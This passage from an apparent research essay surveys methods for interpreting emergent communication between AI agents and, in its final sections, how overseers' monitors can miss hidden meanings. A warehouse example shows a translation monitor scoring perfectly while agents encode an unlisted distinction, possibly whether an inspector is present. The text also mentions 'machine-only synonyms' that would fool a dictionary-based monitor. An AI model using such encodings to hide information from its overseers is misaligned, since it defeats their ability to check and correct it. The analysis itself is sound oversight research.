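| Diagonal | One symbol gives the sum of the colour and shape numbers, and the other helps identify the object among those with the same sum |
| Rotated | One symbol for the difference of the two numbers and one for the sum |
| Entangled | As in the rotated code, but the numbers run in a circle |
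| Holistic | An unrelated pair of symbols for each object |
| Random | Two randomly chosen symbols, so that different objects may share a message |

The researchers rated the codes by topsim, posdis, bosdis, context independence, tree reconstruction error (TRE), generalization, and conflict count, which counts departures from a one-to-one match between symbols and values. The trivially compositional code scored well on all seven measures, but TRE was the only one on which all six non-trivially compositional codes scored well. Most of the other measures recognised simple cases such as negation and order-sensitivity.

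To test generalisation, the researchers trained a new network to interpret each code on 80% of the objects and tested it on the rest. It did poorly on five of the six non-trivial codes, although all of them follow rules. The network may have lacked the capacity to learn those rules, or may have been biased towards simpler ones. This is another reason not to infer memorisation from failure on new objects.

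TRE did well because it lets the researcher choose the composition rule, but this freedom needs a limit. Andreas proved that an unrestricted rule can be a lookup table that lists the right message for each combination of values. Every code with one message per object then counts as compositional, even a random one.

The small neural network that Korbak and colleagues tried as a composition rule had this problem with random messages. It also fitted the context-sensitive code badly, so a more powerful rule was not even consistently better at recognising structure.

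One way to set a limit is to test the rule on objects that we did not use to fit it. A lookup table for half the objects does not cover the other half. Mu and Goodman used this approach when they trained a network to combine messages and tested it on new concepts. The other way is to count the complexity of the rule against the language. *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality* (2024) adds up the lengths of the shortest descriptions of the language, the sentences in it, the rule that gives the sentences their meanings, and any remaining errors. The entangled code needs only two short formulas for all its objects, while a lookup table for the holistic code needs a separate entry for each. We have to approximate these lengths because no algorithm can find the shortest description in every case.

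### Rules that networks learn and people do not

An unexpected rule may be easy for a network but hard for a person. Perkins studied this with six artificial grammars. They all describe an object by its attributes but build the message differently:

- **CONCAT** has a short word for each value and puts the words in a fixed order, so that a red circle might be "redcir".
- **PERM** rearranges the letters of every CONCAT message in the same way. One such arrangement turns "redcir" into "crreid" and "redbox" into "brxeod".
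- **PROJ** converts the message into a row of numbers, multiplies it by a random matrix, and reads off a new symbol at each position. Each new symbol can depend on the whole original message.
- **ROT** adds each symbol to the running total of the symbols before it. If we number the letters from a = 0 to z = 25 and start again after z, "redcir" becomes "rvyaiz" and "blucir" becomes "bmgiqh". The word for "circle" looks different after each colour.
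- **SHUFDET** keeps the words whole but changes their order depending on the value of the last attribute. The sender might use "redcir" for a red circle but "boxred" for a red box.
- **HOL** has an unrelated message for each object.

Networks learned to produce these messages as 20-symbol strings for objects with five attributes of ten values each. The table shows how many training steps they needed to get 80% of the symbols right, as a multiple of the number needed for CONCAT. Perkins stopped training when this multiple reached 20.

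| Network | PERM | PROJ | ROT | SHUFDET | HOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer feed-forward | 1.0 | 2.1 | over 20 | 7 | over 20 |
| One-layer LSTM | 1.0 | 2.2 | 7 | 1.6 | over 20 |
| Two-layer LSTM | 0.9 | 1.9 | 4.6 | 1.4 | over 20 |
| One-layer transformer | 1.0 | 2.5 | 10 | 2.1 | over 20 |
| Two-layer transformer | 1.1 | 2.2 | 10.4 | 2.0 | over 20 |

All the networks learned PERM about as fast as CONCAT, and PROJ in about twice the time. ROT was much harder, but the LSTMs and transformers still learned it faster than HOL, so they must have exploited some of its structure. The feed-forward network was slow to learn SHUFDET, which Perkins presents as a grammar that people understand but networks learn slowly. The LSTMs, however, learned it faster than PROJ or ROT.

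People learned the grammars in an online game called "Secret Spy Codes", in which they saw coloured shapes and had to write the code for each one. In one version, the words were three-letter English abbreviations, such as "grn" and "tri", for five colours and five shapes. The examples left out three of the 25 combinations, which players could get right only by working out the rule. The other version had only nine objects and used random two-letter strings as words. Between 15 and 21 people played with each grammar in each version.

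The table compares their accuracy on the missing combinations with the scores. The second column summarizes the results for posdis, bosdis, topsim, TRE and a simplified residual entropy. The third gives the exact residual entropy from a smaller world with three attributes.

| Grammar | Scores | Residual entropy (low is good) | People, English-like words | People, random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
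| CONCAT | High | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| PERM | High | 0 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| PROJ | Low | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| ROT | Low | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| SHUFDET | Low | 0.23 | 0.7 | 0.06 |

With English-like words, the overall verdict matched the human results for CONCAT, PROJ and ROT. But SHUFDET scored low even though people learned it about as well as CONCAT, and PERM scored high even though most people could not work it out. ROT also had a nearly perfect score on exact residual entropy, but people got almost none of the missing combinations right. A score can therefore underestimate or overestimate how well people will understand a language.

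These differences may have arisen simply because people recognised "red" and "box", since CONCAT and SHUFDET preserve the English abbreviations while PERM, PROJ and ROT destroy them. With random words, accuracy on the missing combinations was low for every grammar, even CONCAT, so we can't use that version to learn whether people find some of the rules easier once they know the words. The estimates for CONCAT, PERM and SHUFDET in the English-like version also have margins of about 0.2 either way.

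People and networks are sometimes more alike. Galke and Raviv describe a replication of a study in which people learned languages with different amounts of structure. Like the people, small recurrent networks and the language model GPT-3 generalized better from the more structured languages.

If we suspect a particular rule, we can often undo it and recalculate the score. For SHUFDET, we can group the messages by the value of the last attribute and score each group separately, because word order is constant within a group. For ROT, we can subtract each symbol from the next to recover the CONCAT message. If the score rises sharply on objects we did not use to find the rule, the attribute list was probably adequate and the original score was based on the wrong rule.

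### Other attributes

All the grammars in Perkins's experiments describe the same attributes and differ only in how they combine the words. Changing the attributes is different from changing how the words combine, but we cannot always tell the two apart from the messages alone. For example, we can predict every message in the entangled code correctly whether we describe it as combining colour and shape by arithmetic or as simply placing a symbol for their difference next to one for their sum.

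We should report the attribute list and the composition rule together. If several pairs of list and rule fit, the one that gives the shortest complete description is a reasonable default. The receiver's task or its responses to altered messages may give a reason to prefer another pair. If changing one symbol always changes the same attribute in the receiver's output and no others, that attribute is a useful description of what the symbol does.

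A score can also be low because our list of attributes leaves something out. For example, no rule based on colour and shape can predict a symbol that depends only on brightness. To check for this, we can collect inputs that our list describes identically and see whether the sender gives them different messages. If it does, and each input always gets the same message when we repeat it, the differences are not random, and we need to find out what else varies between the inputs. We should also change the distractors if the sender can see them, since it may be comparing the candidates, as the agents that could communicate about random noise probably did.

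To test whether people can learn a protocol with unfamiliar attributes, we would need to change the attributes while keeping the composition rule and the words equally easy. One group could learn a code for the thickness and tilt of stripes, with one word for each, while another learned a code for two diagonal combinations of thickness and tilt, with the same words in the same order. Experiments on category learning suggest that the second group would learn more slowly and depend more on immediate feedback. But people in those experiments learned only one way of dividing the stimuli at a time, so we can't infer from them how well people would handle whole messages.

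## Recovering the categories the agents use

If a protocol scores low because the sender uses attributes missing from the list, we have to find out what those attributes are. Several methods start from the messages or the agents' behaviour. Those that assign meanings all need some vocabulary for describing the situations, and they differ mainly in how much of it the researcher has to supply. The wrapped code for 25 coloured shapes is a convenient test because we already know that its two symbols give the difference and the sum of the colour and shape numbers.

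### Grouping situations by message

The cheapest method is to sort the situations by message, or by the symbol in one position, and look at what each group has in common. In the 25-object code, these objects share a first symbol:

| First symbol | Objects (colour, shape) |
|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3), (4, 4) |
| 1 | (1, 0), (2, 1), (3, 2), (4, 3), (0, 4) |
| 2 | (2, 0), (3, 1), (4, 2), (0, 3), (1, 4) |

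Each group contains every colour once and every shape once, so the symbol can't stand for a colour or a shape. This pattern is noticeable however the colours and shapes are numbered. With this numbering, the groups also form diagonals on a grid, so a person who plots them may well guess "colour minus shape".

A record of past rounds often has only a few situations for each message. To address this, *Analogs of Linguistic Structure in Deep Representations* (2017) uses the network's decoder to work out which situations a message would be true of, including situations from other possible tasks, but someone still has to recognise what those situations share.

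*Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* automates the search for patterns, but it groups the pictures by attribute and not by message. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Divide the pictures into groups by the value of one attribute, such as the first shape, or of a "hyperattribute" derived from the attributes, such as whether both shapes are filled.
2. Within each group, find the message positions where the symbol is always the same.
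3. If several positions vary together from group to group, record their symbols as one pattern.
4. Discard positions that have the same symbol in every group.

The researchers tested the algorithm on pictures of two shapes in one of four spatial relations. In one set-up, the messages had ten symbols, seven of which never changed. One pattern in the other three positions indicated that both shapes were filled, but not which was the square and which was the circle. The algorithm could detect this only because the researchers had included "both filled" in their list of attributes. It found no pattern for the spatial relation, and the researchers concluded that the messages did not convey it.

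That conclusion needs a further test, because ASRD can miss information that the whole message carries. In the 25-object code, no position is constant among objects of the same colour, although the whole message determines the colour exactly. ASRD would find nothing in this code until somebody added the difference and the sum as hyperattributes. To test the conclusion about the spatial relation, we could calculate how much uncertainty about the relation remains once we know the whole message.

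The algorithm also found 12 to 25 rules per sender in a game with photographs of people, animals and round objects. The agents succeeded in this game about 95% of the time, and topographic similarity was close to 0. For one sender, each rule tied a whole string of symbols to a single value, such as "skateboarding". None of the algorithm's four steps checks whether a rule could have arisen by chance, so some of these rules may be coincidences.

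### Changing the input or the message

Grouping can suggest what a symbol stands for, but two properties that always occur together will produce the same groups. We can separate them by changing one thing at a time and recording the effect. For the 25-object code, with all numbers running in a circle of five, the results would be:

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Raise the object's colour number by 1 | Both symbols rise by 1 |
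| Raise its shape number by 1 | First symbol falls by 1, second rises by 1 |
| Raise both numbers by 1 | First symbol stays the same, second rises by 2 |
| Raise the first symbol by 1 | Receiver's colour rises by 3 and its shape by 2 |
| Raise the second symbol by 1 | Receiver's colour rises by 3 and its shape by 3 |

Raising the first symbol raises the difference between colour and shape by 1 and changes their sum by 5, which equals 0 on the circle. Raising the second symbol raises the sum by 1 and doesn't change the difference. Each symbol therefore controls only one of the new attributes.

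These experiments work even if we numbered the colours arbitrarily. Replacing a first symbol of 0 with a 1 always turns a given colour into the same other colour, whatever the second symbol is. If we follow these replacements from colour to colour, we pass through all five and return to the start, which gives us the circular order the code depends on.

We need access to the receiver for this, and the altered message must be one it could plausibly get. All 25 possible messages occur in our code, but in a language with long messages, most random changes produce strings that were not in the receiver's training. In a game with pictures, we also need candidates that differ in one property at a time, and somebody has to think of those properties.

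Carmeli and colleagues used a similar idea in the first stage of their two-stage training method. They showed the sender at least two targets that shared a single concept, such as a blue circle and a blue square, and averaged its internal representations of them. If a trained sender accepts sets of pictures, we could probe it in the same way with pictures that share only a suspected property.

Researchers can also intervene on training. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) requires an ablation or intervention before anyone attributes a structure in a protocol to the agents' environment. For example, if a symbol seems to stand for brightness, agents retrained in a world of constant brightness should not develop such a symbol.

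### Meaning as a belief about the situation

In a driving game, two agents that cannot see each other must cross an intersection without colliding, and they can exchange messages. Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017), in *Translating Neuralese*, wanted to translate such messages, which were lists of numbers they called "neuralese", into English. Nobody speaks both languages, so they had no pairs of messages and sentences to learn from. They proposed that two messages mean the same thing if both give a listener the same belief about the speaker's situation.

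Let x_a be what the speaker observes, x_b what the listener observes, and z the message. The belief is the probability of each possible x_a after the listener receives z:

$$\beta(z,x_b)=p(x_a\mid z,x_b)=\frac{p(z\mid x_a)\,p(x_a,x_b)}{\sum_{x'_a}p(z\mid x'_a)\,p(x'_a,x_b)}$$

The quality of a translation from z to z′ is the average divergence between the two beliefs, over the contexts in which the messages might occur:

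$$q(z,z')=\mathbb{E}\big[D_{KL}\big(\beta(z,X_b)\,\|\,\beta(z',X_b)\big)\mid z,z'\big]$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence D_KL is 0 when the beliefs are identical and grows the more they differ. The best translation is the phrase with the lowest q.

Suppose a world has red and blue circles and squares, and a sender uses A for red circles and red squares. People playing the same game usually say "thing" and only occasionally say "red" or "red circle".

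| Phrase | Belief it produces | Divergence from the belief produced by A |
|---|---|---|
| "red" | Half on each red object | 0 |
| "thing" | A quarter on each object | 1 bit |
| "red circle" | Certainty about the red circle | Infinite, because it rules out the red square |

A conventional translation system would choose "thing", the phrase people use most often in the situations where the sender uses A. Matching beliefs gives "red", however rarely people say it. Andreas and colleagues prove more generally that if one of several human strategies corresponds exactly to the agents' strategy, and no two strategies share a phrase, matching beliefs picks the right one.

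They considered defining meaning by the listener's action instead, but this can produce false translations. In their example, one language has a word for each of three shapes, while the other distinguishes only "few" sides from "many". The listener has to choose which lever to pull based on the shape's size. Translating "hexagon" as "few" makes the listener pull the correct lever, but leaves it with a false belief about the shape.

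A translation that preserves beliefs also limits the loss from bad actions. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the divergence is at most D (in natural-log units), a listener who chooses the best action for its beliefs loses at most √(2D) in average reward. This limit is useful only for close translations. At a divergence of 0.02 the limit is 0.2, but at 0.5 it is 1, which is already the largest possible loss.

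Andreas and colleagues tested the method on colours, bird photographs and the driving game. The listener chose between two possibilities, so guessing would succeed half the time.

| Game | Direction | Conventional criterion | Belief matching | Speaker and listener share a language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | Agent to human | 0.72 | 0.86 | Agents 1.00 |
| Colours | Human to agent | 0.70 | 0.73 | Humans 0.83 |
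| Birds | Agent to human | 0.57 | 0.75 | Agents 0.95 |
| Birds | Human to agent | 0.55 | 0.60 | Humans 0.77 |
| Driving | Agent to human | 0.45 | 0.57 | Agents 0.85 |
| Driving | Human to agent | 0.45 | 0.61 | Humans 0.77 |

The human listener in these tests was a statistical model that agreed with real people's judgments 83% of the time for colours and 77% for the other two games, so the results call for some caution. Belief matching did better in every comparison, and translated colour messages were slightly more informative to the model listener than people's own words. The driving results were only a little above chance. When an agent drove with a recorded human partner, belief matching also earned a slightly higher reward than the conventional criterion (1.54 against 1.49), but the completion rate was 67% for both.

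The method needs a description of the situations and a set of human messages about them. For the driving game, the researchers recorded nearly 400 games between people. The translations can only be phrases that people used, so a category that nobody has a phrase for is translated as the nearest available one.

In our 25-object code, if people name a colour and a shape, belief matching translates all 25 whole messages perfectly, but the result is a dictionary with no rule. The first symbol alone has no good translation. A 0 in first position leaves five objects equally likely, and any colour or shape name rules out four of them. The best phrase is "thing", with a divergence of 2.3 bits. A minimum divergence this large is a sign that the players have no phrase for what the symbol conveys.

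### Translation without paired examples

*Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication* (Levy, Paradise and colleagues, 2025) used no human players. Its agents played a game with photographs, using messages of six symbols from a vocabulary of 64. The researchers then took a language model trained on English and trained it further on the agents' messages and on ordinary captions for the photographs, without matching captions to messages. The model learned to translate by repairing corrupted sentences in both languages and by translating sentences into the other language and back.

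The translations scored 6.1 to 9.2 on BLEU, which measures the word sequences they share with the pictures' human-written captions on a scale from 0 to 100. Messages from untrained agents scored 0.07, and Chinese captions translated by the same method scored 5.65, though from a smaller collection. A second score, which compares the text with the picture itself, was 0.18 to 0.19 for the translations, 0.15 for the untrained agents and 0.29 for the human-written captions. The translations were therefore less than a third of the way from the untrained agents' score to that of the human-written captions.

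The untrained agents are also a weak baseline. None of the word sequences in their translations appeared in the training text, so the output was probably not fluent English. A fluent caption for the wrong photograph would share phrases such as "standing in a field" with the right one and score well above 0.07. Shuffling the finished translations among the photographs would show how much of the BLEU score comes from fluency alone.

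In one version of the game, all ten candidates belonged to the same category, so if the target contained a giraffe, every candidate did. The agents still found the target 70.5% of the time. Levy and colleagues suspect that the agents used properties such as camera angle, background and object size. The translations nevertheless scored 7.4, the second highest of the four versions. A translation earns credit for the word "giraffe", even though it doesn't help the receiver find the target in this game, and people seldom mention the camera angle in a caption.

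The system also added details that were not in the picture, in one case "and a mouse". Levy and colleagues attribute this to the narrow range of caption lengths in training. A reader who sees only the translation cannot tell an invented detail from a real one. This makes unsupervised translation riskier for protocols with unfamiliar categories than belief matching, which at least gives the distance between the best phrase and the original.

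### Descriptions written by a language model

A language model can propose descriptions that are not on the experimenter's list of attributes. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* suggests giving a model examples of the agents' behaviour paired with states of their environment, and asking it to describe the language in ordinary words. The paper argues that this does not contaminate the agents' language with human concepts, since the model only interprets the language and never takes part in it. That seems right, but human concepts still influence which descriptions the model proposes.

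The prompt can restrict the model further. In *GlossoGen* (2026), one agent reports an environmental failure, another replies with a coded procedure, and a language model annotates their messages. The prompt includes a grammar worked out separately for each protocol, so the model does not have to assume a fixed word order. But the grammar describes how the protocol expresses four "slots" (template, face, duration and intensity) that the game's designers chose. If the agents also distinguished urgent from routine repairs, an annotation using only these slots would not record that distinction.

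When the agents are language models, we can ask them to explain their codes. *From Signals to Structure* (2026) asks the sender to give a reason of up to 20 words with each message. In a sample round, the target is a small blue circle, but the sender explains that "A B A" means a small red circle and that the receiver can find the target by elimination. We can test this hypothesis about the code by sending the same message when a small red circle is among the candidates.

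For any model-written description, I would keep the writing and the testing apart:

1. Give a language model half of the situations with their messages, and ask for several descriptions of the code.
2. Give each description, without the examples, to a second model or a simple program, and have it predict the messages for the other half.
3. Repeat both steps with the messages shuffled among the situations.

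Withholding the examples in the second step matters because a model with access to them may predict new messages by analogy, even if the written description is wrong.

### Scores that use only the messages

Some measures need no description of the situations. Boldt and Mortensen (2024), in *XferBench*, measure how well a protocol prepares a neural network for learning human languages:

1. Train a small language model on 15 million symbols of the agents' messages.
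2. Reset the layers that represent individual symbols, and keep the rest.
3. Train the model on two million tokens (words or parts of words) of a human language, and measure how well it predicts new text.
4. Do this separately for ten languages and average the results.

Models that had first trained on another human language did best. Models first trained on emergent languages or on simple artificial languages made of nested brackets came next. Models first trained on random symbols did worse than models with no earlier training.

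In *Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language* (2025), Boldt and Mortensen searched for the game settings that gave the best score. The resulting languages scored better than all the earlier emergent languages they tested, but better than only one of the human ones, a Hindi corpus with an unusually poor score. Protocols with more varied symbols tended to score better (the correlation between symbol entropy and score was −0.57, and lower scores are better). These results may help researchers who want artificial training data, but they don't show what a symbol means.

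*The Grammar of Emergent Languages* (2020) also works from the messages alone. It constructs a grammar for them and compares the length of the resulting description with those for shuffled and random messages. A shorter description is evidence that the symbols follow some order, but again it doesn't show what they stand for.

Any such measure fails on the 25-object code. If the objects are equally common, each of the 25 possible messages occurs equally often. The same is true of the colour-then-shape language, of a codebook that assigns the 25 messages arbitrarily, and of random pairs of symbols. Boldt and Mortensen similarly warn that a perfectly regular language for evenly distributed attributes can have the same symbol frequencies as random text.

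*Morpheme Induction for Emergent Language* recovers meanings, but only from messages already annotated with meanings. Its algorithm, CSAR, takes messages paired with sets of labels such as {blue, circle} and looks for morphemes, the smallest pieces of a message that have a meaning. It counts how often each string of symbols occurs with each set of labels, selects the pair with the highest mutual information, removes that pair from the data, and repeats.

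On artificial languages with known morphemes, the algorithm did much better than word-alignment methods from machine translation. In five emergent languages, the average morpheme was 1.5 to 3.1 symbols long, which counts against scores that treat each symbol as a word. One language had 223 morphemes, although it had only 16 values to express (four attributes with four values each). In all five, it was more common for one meaning to have several forms than for one form to have several meanings.

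The average morpheme covered 1.0 to 1.6 labels, which the researchers take as a sign of compositionality. But this number depends on the labels. Suppose we apply the algorithm to the 25-object code and mark each symbol with its position. With colours and shapes as labels, no symbol on its own carries information about any single label, so the algorithm would return 25 whole messages with two labels each. With the difference and the sum as labels, it would return ten symbols with one label each. Like ASRD, the algorithm can make a good list of labels more useful, but the experimenter still has to supply that list.

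### Matches that arise by chance

A longer list of candidate attributes creates the opposite problem, because some of them will match any code by accident. Suppose a sender randomly gives symbol A to five of ten pictures and B to the other five. There are 252 ways to choose the five pictures that get A. An unrelated yes-or-no attribute that also divides the pictures five and five has a 2/252, or 1 in 126, chance of matching the symbols perfectly, because either of its values may go with A.

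| Unrelated attributes tried | Chance of at least one perfect match |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% |
| 10 | 8% |
| 100 | 55% |
| 573 | 99% |

The last row has 573 attributes, as many as the list Lazaridou and colleagues used for cats and sofas. Allowing combinations of two attributes adds more than 160,000 pairs to try. Four controls guard against chance matches.

As in re-scoring under several lists, we can shuffle the messages and repeat the whole search each time. In our example, 99% of the shuffles would also produce a perfect match, so the original match is no evidence of anything. *Beyond pass or fail* (2026), an analysis of the Turing test, shuffles the labels and reruns the modelling to get the right baseline for scores that cannot fall below zero and so average above zero by chance. Shuffling can also reveal structure opposite to what the researcher expected. People tend to use short words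 for common things, but in *LazImpa* (2020), ordinary agents used significantly longer messages on average than they would have if the same messages had been reassigned at random.

Testing on held-out situations removes most accidental matches. If we try all 573 attributes, about four or five will match the first ten pictures by chance. Each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of also predicting the symbols for ten new pictures.

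Penalizing long descriptions achieves something similar without new data. Stating which five of the ten pictures get A takes about 8 bits. Naming one of 573 attributes takes 9.2 bits, and specifying which of its values goes with A takes one more, so the explanation is longer than the facts it explains. For 1,000 pictures divided evenly, listing which ones get A would take about 995 bits, so an attribute that reproduced the list in 10.2 bits would be a real discovery.

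Finally, the description should predict what the receiver does, because a symbol may reliably accompany a property that the receiver ignores. To test whether A means "bright", we can send A with two candidates that differ only in brightness, and then with two that differ only in a rival property such as size. Levy and colleagues propose a version of this test for English translations as future work. They would translate a message into English and back, then have the receiver judge how much of the original has survived.

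### Cracking the 25-object code

With these controls, an investigator who knew only the colours, shapes and messages could proceed as follows.

1. Put 12 of the 25 objects aside at random, and choose a family of simple rules before looking at the messages. One such family is m = ac + bs + k, mod 5, where a, b and k are whole numbers from 0 to 4. It contains 125 rules for each symbol.
2. Group the other 13 objects by their first symbol. No colour or shape occurs twice in any group, which suggests a rule that combines the two. The rule c − s (a = 1, b = 4, k = 0) fits all 13 objects. The same search gives c + s for the second symbol.
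3. Shuffle the messages among the 13 objects and search the family again. The best rule for the first symbol will now usually fit only six or seven of them.
4. Predict the messages for the 12 objects put aside. The rules get all of them right, while a rule that had fitted by accident would get about one first symbol in five.
5. Compare the lengths. Two rules from a family of 125 take about 14 bits to specify, and a codebook that assigns 25 messages to 25 objects takes about 84. Describing the family itself costs something too, but it would have to cost 70 bits to cancel the advantage.
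6. Change one symbol at a time and check that the receiver's colour and shape move as the rules predict.

The investigator needed colour and shape to describe the objects, but did not need to list "difference" and "sum", because the family of rules could generate them. A bigger family would cover more codes but also produce more accidental matches. If the investigator did not know how the colours were numbered, they could first recover a circular order from the receiver's responses, or include all the numberings in the search.

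### Structure that we can detect but not name

A sender may use a category that no rule can build from the available descriptions. In the 25-object world, suppose it also adds a third symbol that depends on the texture of the surface, which nobody recorded. We can still measure how much the description fails to explain:

$$\text{unexplained information}=H(M\mid D)-H(M\mid X)$$

M is the message, D is our description of the situation, and X is the complete input, including any distractors the sender can see. The first term is the uncertainty about the message that remains once we know the description. The second is the uncertainty that remains once we know the complete input, which we can estimate by showing the sender the same input many times. If the third symbol has two equally common values and is always determined by the texture, the first term is 1 bit and the second is 0. That leaves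 1 bit of structure that our description doesn't capture.

A large value may also come from an arbitrary code for individual pictures, which contains no category. To distinguish such a code from a category, we can train a separate network to predict the symbol from some of the pictures and test it on others. If it predicts well, the symbol follows some regular property of the input. We can then replace the symbol in real messages to test whether the receiver depends on it.

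By this point we know that the category exists, how much information it carries and whether it affects behaviour, and we can sort new pictures by it. We still have no word for it, and a language model or translation system asked to name it will give the nearest human concept. To get further, someone would have to learn the category from examples and perhaps invent a name.

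## Overseeing agents whose concepts have no human name

People who oversee working agents may have to decide whether to trust a protocol long before anyone has learned its categories. A meaning score gives them a quick answer, but both low and high scores can mislead them. A low score may lead them to forbid a protocol that people could learn, like the low-scoring grammar that people in Perkins's experiment learned about as well as the most regular one. A protocol may also get a high score because its messages express every listed attribute, even though they also carry a distinction that nobody listed. A misleading high score is more dangerous because it gives nobody a reason to look further.

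### A perfect score that misses what matters

Suppose two agents handle parcels in a warehouse. Each parcel has a label showing a red or blue circle or square. The sender sees the label and can also detect whether the parcel is damp. The receiver either ships the parcel or throws it away. The overseer's attribute list contains only colour and shape. The sender has four words (A for red, B for blue, C for circle and D for square), and it changes their order when a parcel is damp:

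| Label | Dry parcel | Damp parcel |
|---|---|---|
| red circle | A C | C A |
| red square | A D | D A |
| blue circle | B C | C B |
| blue square | B D | D B |
| Receiver's action | ships it | throws it away |

The overseer's monitor looks up each word and reports, for example, "red, circle". These reports are always correct. If half of the parcels are damp, the scores for bosdis, context independence and CBM are all 1, but someone who reads only the reports can predict the receiver's action no better than a coin toss.

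Posdis is 0 here because each position gives the colour half the time and the shape the other half. An overseer might investigate, or might attribute the score to free word order, which many human languages have. The warning also weakens when damp parcels are rare, with posdis rising to 0.91 if one parcel in 100 is damp. A monitor that always predicts "ships it" is then right 99% of the time, but it is wrong about every parcel that the receiver throws away.

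The measure of unexplained information from the previous section detects the extra distinction. It is 1 bit if half of the parcels are damp, but only 0.08 bits if one in 100 is, which is easy to dismiss as noise. A more direct check is to rebuild every message from the monitor's report, always with the colour first, and give the rebuilt messages to the receiver. If the receiver's behaviour changes, the report has left out something that the receiver uses. In our example, the receiver would start shipping damp parcels. The overseer can run this test without suspecting that dampness matters.

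The sender in this example is doing something useful, but the messages and scores would look the same if the word order depended on whether an inspector was in the room.

### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Once an overseer knows that a translation is incomplete, people may be able to learn the missing concept from examples. The best evidence that experts can do this comes from chess. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned the game only by playing against itself. It combines a neural network, which suggests moves and evaluates positions, with a search through possible continuations. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts in the program that human players lack. They proceeded as follows:

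1. Take two versions of AlphaZero, one stronger than the other, and collect positions where they prefer different moves. This favours ideas that the program learned late.
2. In each position, compare the line of play that the search prefers with lines that it rejects. Look for a direction v in the network's internal activations that separates them:

$$\min_v \lVert v\rVert_1\quad\text{such that}\quad v\cdot z_t^{+}\ \ge\ v\cdot z_t^{-}\ \text{ for all } t$$

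3. Find an earlier version of AlphaZero that agrees with the final one on fewer than 20% of the positions that exemplify the concept. Train it on some of these positions, and keep the concept only if it improves on the others. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
4. Keep only concepts that are easier to reconstruct from the network's activations on AlphaZero's games than from its activations on human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts.

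In the formula, z⁺ and z⁻ are the activations after t moves of the preferred and rejected lines. Minimizing the sum of the absolute values of the entries in v keeps most entries at zero, so the concept contains little irrelevant information. The solver also has to exclude v = 0, which satisfies the inequalities trivially. If AlphaZero chooses a line to avoid something, the inequality is reversed.

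Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of a world championship title, then solved puzzles based on three or four concepts each. They studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles, then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. They received no names or descriptions for the concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
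|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a square that AlphaZero reached in two moves. AlphaZero first put the bishop where a pawn could chase it away, then retreated it. The pawn's advance weakens Black's king, which makes a queen sacrifice possible several moves later. The grandmaster solved none of four puzzles on this concept before studying it and two of four afterward. The researchers tried to describe the concept in words but warned that their explanation might not capture it fully.

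Some lessons failed. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier version of the study, describes a concept that involves giving up material for space. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson but not in a new puzzle afterwards. Grandmasters also often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but played something else, perhaps because they trusted familiar strategies more.

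The statistical evidence is weaker than the published standard error implies. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. But results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. If each concept counts as one observation, that spread implies a standard error of at least 0.3, which puts the gain less than three standard errors above zero instead of seven. The study also had no control group of grandmasters who studied random positions from AlphaZero's games, so some of the improvement may come from learning to expect strange moves in general, as the researchers acknowledge.

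The study still gives an overseer some reason for optimism, because experts seem to have learned concepts that nobody had named. But the researchers had selected concepts that another network could learn from examples, and the grandmasters they taught were among the best players in the world. Even so, the grandmasters disagreed with AlphaZero on more than half of the final puzzles, so a person with their level of understanding could not reliably predict what the program would do.

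### Giving a model's concepts new words

Schut and colleagues used puzzles to avoid putting the concepts into words. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue for inventing new words instead. If we call something in a network "sentiment", we tend to assume that it matches our own concept, and a new word reminds us that it may not. They accept that a long description in ordinary language might work, but a single word is easier to reuse and combine with others.

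Their method adds a word w to a language model's vocabulary and trains only its embedding E_w, the list of numbers that represents the word inside the model:

$$\min_{E_w}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(x,y_c,y_r)\big]$$

Here x is a request that contains the new word, y_c is an answer that shows the intended concept, and y_r is one that does not. The loss 𝓛 falls as the model becomes more likely to answer with y_c rather than y_r. Everything else in the model stays fixed, so it behaves as before when the word is absent.

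In one experiment, researchers trained a word for what Google's open model Gemma itself rates as "good". Gemma scored several of its own answers to each request, and the researchers trained the word on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. When they used it to ask for "extremely good" answers, Gemma scored its answers 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not good" answers. When asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely not good in this sense, Gemma refused on safety grounds. The word helped the researchers see that Gemma rates refusals poorly.

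In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues trained new words for seven concepts, such as flattery and wrong answers. They then asked the model what each word meant and tested its explanation by replacing the word with it in the request. On average, the new words closed 92% of the gap between the model's usual answers and the training examples, the model's longer explanations closed 83%, and its best one-word synonyms closed 39%. The word for answers that use "like" very often closed the whole gap, but its explanation closed only 32%.

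Gemma listed a stranger synonym, "lack", for a word the researchers had trained to mean single-sentence answers. When they asked Gemma for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request to a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reduced the median length from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call such words machine-only synonyms. If two models used "lack" this way in messages to each other, a monitor that relied on an English dictionary would misread the messages.

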